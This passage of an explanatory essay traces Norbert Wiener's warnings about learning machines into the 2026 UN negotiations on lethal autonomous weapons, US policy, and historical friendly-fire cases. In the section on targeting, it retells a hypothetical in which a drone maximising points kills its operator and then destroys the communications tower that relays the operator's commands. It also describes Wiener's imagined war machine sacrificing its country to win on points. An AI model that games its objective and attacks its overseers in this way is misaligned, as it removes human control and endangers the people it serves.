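The literary scholar Katherine Hayles sees the conflict within Wiener. In a book chapter that Schultz (1999) posted online, she writes that he valued free, rational individuals and opposed lobotomy, but also used cybernetics to make "more effective killing machines". The tension is real, but that phrase is too strong a description of his predictor, which was never deployed.

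### Was Wiener an alarmist?

Pessimists Archive treats Wiener as an early case of a distinguished expert frightening the public. It presents Samuel of IBM as the company man who had to answer a famous scientist with a good conscience, and concludes that Wiener's predictions did not come true.

The prediction about jobs is the best evidence for this. Wiener wrote in 1950 that automation would cause unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke". His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), thought the trend was moving towards his prediction. But American unemployment was about 5 per cent in 2015, compared with roughly 25 per cent in 1933. Wiener also had no good evidence for his suspicion that governments were developing a learning machine to launch nuclear weapons.

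Wiener's war-game argument is harder to dismiss because it was a conditional warning. No government is known to have let a learning machine start a nuclear war, so the lack of a disaster is not evidence against him. He was also calmer than some of the headlines about him. In the 1964 interview, he said robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people chose to leave everything to them.

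Sceptics as well as admirers have read the later debate about autonomous weapons back into Wiener's work. He wrote of winning "a nominal victory on points" when describing a machine that chose a nation's policy in a nuclear war, but Pessimists Archive describes the phrase as a warning about autonomous weapons.

Writers have also been too quick to assume that Wiener influenced the campaign. Pessimists Archive says he "no doubt influenced" today's worried experts, but gives no example. Technology and Society lists the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, among those who continued his legacy. But the conferences grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955.

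Wiener's documented influence is narrower. Weizenbaum used Wiener's 1960 article to criticize military software, Stuart Russell used it to explain the danger of misstated purposes, and CPSR adopted Wiener as a model of professional conduct. The more immediate causes of the campaign against autonomous weapons were armed drones, the laws of war and the success of the landmine treaty, and it would probably have begun without him. Published citations can't show what the campaign's founders read as students or heard from older colleagues such as Suchman. Letters, reading lists or asking the campaigners directly might fill some of these gaps.

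## How do Wiener's arguments fare in today's debate on autonomous weapons?

Wiener worried about a machine that would choose when to start a nuclear war. Diplomats in Geneva are debating much smaller machines, such as drones and automatic guns, but some of the issues are the same. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

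A drone with no pilot on board is still a remote-controlled weapon, not an autonomous one, if somebody watches its video, picks a target and tells it to attack. An autonomous weapon can also work without AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives into the radar.

Governments took years to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), described weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group settled the wording in September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in a United Nations transcript that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. He also said that soldiers select the targets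 when they send a weapon against a particular tank formation, but the weapon selects them when soldiers tell it to look for tanks.

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the weapon does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, an American ship's gun | When to switch on automatic mode | Detects incoming missiles and shoots at them |
| Harpy | Where and when to launch | Finds a radar and attacks it |
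| Harop, a later Israeli drone | Which target to attack, from live video | Flies to the area and homes in |
| Many Ukrainian attack drones | Which vehicle or position to attack | Steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link |

Phalanx and Harpy are autonomous by this definition, at least in those modes, and armed forces have had them for decades. They attack missiles and radars. It is much harder to confirm that a machine has selected people to attack.

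The best-known case is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" in 2020 by drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel said that the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to its operator. But it did not establish that the weapon was used in that mode or that it killed anyone, and a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person or software chose its target.

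Activists say drones that attack targets independently have been used in some conflict zones, but not yet widely, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A Reuters report carried by ThePrint more cautiously describes the weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as AI-assisted and semi-autonomous.

### The talks in Geneva

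States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and they later set up a formal expert group. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles.

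Campaigners hoped for a treaty mandate at the 2021 review conference and didn't get one. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support, as Human Rights Watch (2021) reported. In 2023 the parties told the experts to draft elements of "an instrument", without saying whether it would be binding.

The experts finished on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their report includes the definition and says human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening it, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final version dropped the references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In March, a Belgian delegate had warned colleagues against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according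 to the women's peace organization WILPF.

The United Nations General Assembly has no such veto, so its votes show more clearly where governments stand. In resolution 80/57, from December 2025, the Assembly asked the treaty's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

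The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled immediately because Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union take part. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of how the proposal was weakened. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia refused, and by 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks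 to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

So on 21 November the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. But Reuters' Emma Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, wrote that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome.

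Governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. In the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with governments voluntarily describing their own practice. Israel was willing to keep talking but stressed that the experts' report did not commit anyone to a particular kind of instrument. India also wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatizing new technology.

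Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted it to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its delegate was evidently tired of the expert group's open-ended discussions and described the group's mandate as finished.

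### American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires them to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require anyone to approve each shot, and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

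The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. It exempts systems that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 cited the directive's 2023 version. Anthropic's contract had been stricter, ruling out fully autonomous weapons.

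Several of the directive's requirements would have pleased Wiener. Operators need a display that shows the weapon's actual state, like his railway telltales, and a clear way to switch the weapon off. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If it changes through machine learning, the Pentagon has to test it again. But the Pentagon mostly checks its own compliance in private, and a future defense secretary could rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

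### Does a weapon attack what its commander meant?

Wiener's imaginary war machine maximized a score and could sacrifice the country to do it. Most autonomous weapons today have a much narrower task, which is to attack whatever matches a target description. They can still apply that description too literally. A radar next to a hospital matches the target description of Harpy, which attacks radars, as well as one in an empty field.

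In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points by destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade an attack, it killed the operator. When it lost points for that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The story spread around the world before Hamilton explained that it was a thought experiment and no simulation had been run. The story applies Wiener's argument to a drone, but it is evidence only that people who test weapons still think of that argument.

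In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes a real case from the Iraq war. On 2 April 2003, an American Patriot missile battery detected what looked like an incoming missile. Its commander ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the threat was real, meaning only to prepare to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to let it fire. It shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

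The strongest reply is that this was bad design and training, which engineers and officers can fix without a treaty. Weapons in service also don't usually rewrite their own instructions. A weapon set to attack radars won't switch to power stations on its own.

The treaty talks included a proposed rule for weapons that might change their own missions or targets. Norway regretted that the September report left out "human authorisation of material modifications to mission and target parameters". Such a rule would prevent a weapon from changing its targets until a person approved. France also listed the subject as unfinished. Turkey, by contrast, stated that a weapon could act by itself within limits that a person had authorized earlier. These positions are compatible if the limits are tight, but not if a commander authorizes the weapon to attack "enemy forces" and leaves it to determine what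 that includes.

Wiener's argument is most useful to the negotiators when they consider weapons that learn in the field, because such a weapon might pass every test and then change. The Pentagon's retesting rule covers this problem for American weapons, but the experts' report did not keep a requirement for predictability.

### Can anyone stop it?

Wiener's argument about mismatched time scales is nearly the same as a warning raised at UN talks on military AI in Geneva. Many participants there warned that faster combat decisions would increase the risk of escalation by "leaving less time for informed human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

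Defensive systems are the strongest counterexample to Wiener's argument for human control, because a ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons exempts them from senior review for this reason, and the International Committee of the Red Cross does not want to ban them.

A defensive system can still kill the wrong people. Ten days before the F/A-18 was lost, another Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. People made the final decision, but they accepted the machine's mistake. They needed better information about friendly aircraft. Slowing the machine down would not have helped them much if the target really had been a missile.

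Wiener assumed that people would be unable to supervise a machine because it was fast or hard to understand. In Ukraine, operators often lose control of drones because the enemy jams the radio, even though a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is slow enough for a person to control. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones choose their own targets, and it also makes an off switch useless once the drone is out of contact. Designers can set a time limit before launch, after which the drone lands or destroys itself. Autonomy isn't the only solution to jamming, since both sides have also used drones that trail a long optical fibre, which can't be jammed.

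Diplomacy also has a time-scale problem. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, after the November conference. Five years earlier, Switzerland's ambassador complained that technical development risked "overtaking our deliberations", according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The experts have until 2028 to write rules, and by then the weapons those rules cover may be several generations old.

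### Who is responsible?

Wiener expected the official who pushed the nuclear button to ease his conscience by blaming a machine. One of the 2019 principles rules out this excuse because it bars passing responsibility to a machine, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* recalls. The Red Cross welcomed a similar statement in the September report, that accountability "cannot be transferred to a machine".

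The principle that a person is responsible for what a weapon does is easy to agree on because it doesn't specify which person. Suppose a tested weapon destroys a school bus that it mistook for an army truck. The commander had good reason to trust the weapon, and the programmer knew nothing about the bus. War crimes usually require intent, or at least serious recklessness, so perhaps neither committed one. Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about killer robots started from this gap in responsibility.

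The best reply is that the gap already exists. When a soldier makes an honest mistake with an ordinary missile, there may be no crime either. The law still places duties on states and individuals, and a state can pay compensation even if nobody goes to prison. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States punished nobody, although people had made every important decision. It eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

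Machines could even make it easier to assign responsibility. A weapon can record what its sensors detected and which instructions it had, while a frightened soldier may remember very little. But someone has to keep the record and let investigators read it. Mexico regretted that the September report was weak on traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an attack happened. Without traceability, it would be hard to disprove the claim by Wiener's official that the machine had decided.

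### Is the problem the weapon or the organization?

Wiener called an organization a machine when it used people as parts, without full responsibility for their actions. In "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz make a similar argument about what they call "systematic killing". They think autonomous weapons could encourage detached, procedural killing, in which those who kill lose moral restraint and treat their targets as objects to be sorted.

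The clearest example involves no autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in

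37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 206 hours

or about five working weeks. Ten per cent of the list would be 3,700 people.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every attack and another dropped the bomb, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply. But the approving officer had very little chance to question anything, which was Wiener's test for whether someone had become part of a machine.

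Armed forces can fairly reply that procedures save lives. Lists of hospitals and schools that pilots may not bomb are mechanical rules, as are the tables planners use to estimate how far a blast will reach. A commander who relied on instinct might kill many more civilians. But Wiener didn't object to routine as such. A checklist can give a junior officer a reason to stop an attack, while a quota gives him a reason to keep approving targets.

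Of Wiener's arguments, this one has fared worst in the negotiations. States can agree on what a weapon can do much more easily than on how seriously an officer in another country's headquarters thinks before he gives approval.

### What Wiener left out

Wiener said very little about the laws of war, which dominate the modern debate. One rule, distinction, requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objects. A machine that is good at recognizing these in a test may still attack mostly civilians, because civilians usually outnumber soldiers. Take a made-up weapon that recognizes 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes only 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In a district with 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it would pick out

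- 0.95 × 20 = 19 military trucks
- 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 civilian trucks

so just over half of its targets would be civilian. On a road with the same 20 military trucks and only 50 civilian ones, it would pick out 19 military trucks and 1 civilian one. The weapon is equally accurate in both places. This is a good reason to restrict where such weapons operate, as well as how well they perform. A soldier who is trying to surrender is a harder problem, since he may look to a sensor exactly like one who is still fighting.

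Proportionality is the rule that the civilian harm expected from an attack must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That advantage changes quickly. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while enemy tanks are approaching it and almost none once they have crossed. A commander can judge proportionality just before launching a weapon that will strike within a minute, but if a weapon circles for three hours, that judgement may be out of date when it strikes. Wiener would have recognized part of the difficulty, because somebody would have to tell a machine how many civilian lives an advantage is worth.

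Many people object even to autonomous weapons that obey both rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", as the American broadcaster WZDM reported. In a 2013 report to the UN, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns argued more fully from human dignity that a person should not die because of a calculation by something that can't understand what a life is worth.

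One objection to the dignity argument is that an artillery shell doesn't understand this either, and its victim may be an anonymous point on a map to the crew that fires it. It is not clear that the victim is worse off if a machine chose the point. The argument is more convincing for weapons that pick out individuals by their appearance or behaviour, because that involves a judgement about a person. Wiener's complaint about organizations came close to this argument, but he was thinking of their staff rather than the people they killed.

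Wiener also assumed that only a government could own a dangerous machine, which was reasonable when a computer filled a room. The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that, without a ban, weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals. A treaty would not stop a gang from putting recognition software on a cheap drone, but it might stop arms companies from mass-producing a reliable version that such groups could get from army stores. The effect would depend on how much of the technology was ordinary civilian equipment.

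### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he pointed out that a robot has no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for more evidence before it shoots. He also cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

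Arkin designed software he called an "ethical governor", which checks each attack a robot plans before the robot can fire. It first blocks any attack that breaks a list of prohibitions. Next it checks that the robot's orders require the attack. It then estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and position, and lets the robot fire only if it finds an option that would achieve the objective without excessive harm.

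Arkin's argument directly challenges Wiener because it treats a machine's literal-mindedness as a protection, since a robot that can't break a rule won't break it out of revenge. Arkin claimed only that robots might eventually behave better than people, not that they would be perfect, and he supported a moratorium until they did.

But the governor can only apply its rules to the information it has. If the robot's sensors label an ambulance as a troop carrier, its rules will not forbid attacking it. Noel Sharkey was warning about this earlier step when he said that robots could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Sensors have improved much since 2009, which makes Arkin's case stronger, but enemies also learn to fool them. Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines got past an AI system that had been trained on people walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box,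 and one dressed as a fir tree.

A second problem is that whoever owns the robots also writes their rules. The survey showed that soldiers commit crimes against orders, and a governor might prevent many of those. But governments also order crimes. Some soldiers would refuse, while a robot would follow whatever new list of prohibitions the government gave it. Arkin's argument is therefore stronger for an army that wants to obey the law, and Wiener's early writing was mostly about armies that don't.

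### Is existing law enough?

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and every state in the talks accepts this. If a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in a particular place, using it there is already illegal. A new treaty could add little, and it might stop states from developing more accurate weapons. The United States has often mentioned precision as a possible benefit. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that human control was important but should be left to each state.

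That last point is also the weakness of the position, since states agree on "control" partly because they define it differently. Turkey said that it did not require constant direct control of a weapon, while campaigners want someone to be able to step in and disable it immediately. Austria warned that, without common rules, there would be "a myriad of national approaches". Governments do review new weapons for legality, as the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, although the United States carries out reviews anyway. Governments rarely see the results of other countries' reviews.

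Singapore raised a more practical objection to a treaty. It would welcome binding rules in principle, but said they would hardly be effective if the countries with the most capable weapons did not join. The 1997 landmine treaty supports both sides of this argument. States negotiated it outside the CCW after that forum had failed to agree on a ban. Production and trade fell sharply even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left the treaty because they want mines for their own defence.

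The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent. States adopted it before armies had used such weapons widely, and the major powers joined. But that ban was much easier to achieve, because few generals thought they needed to blind people permanently, while many now think they need autonomous drones.

Campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that expressed support for a treaty during the November conference. But South Africa, which also wants a treaty, had warned in September that splitting the talks between several forums could deepen the divisions. Governments that want binding rules have to decide whether to wait until 2028 for Russia and the United States or write a treaty that neither is likely to sign.
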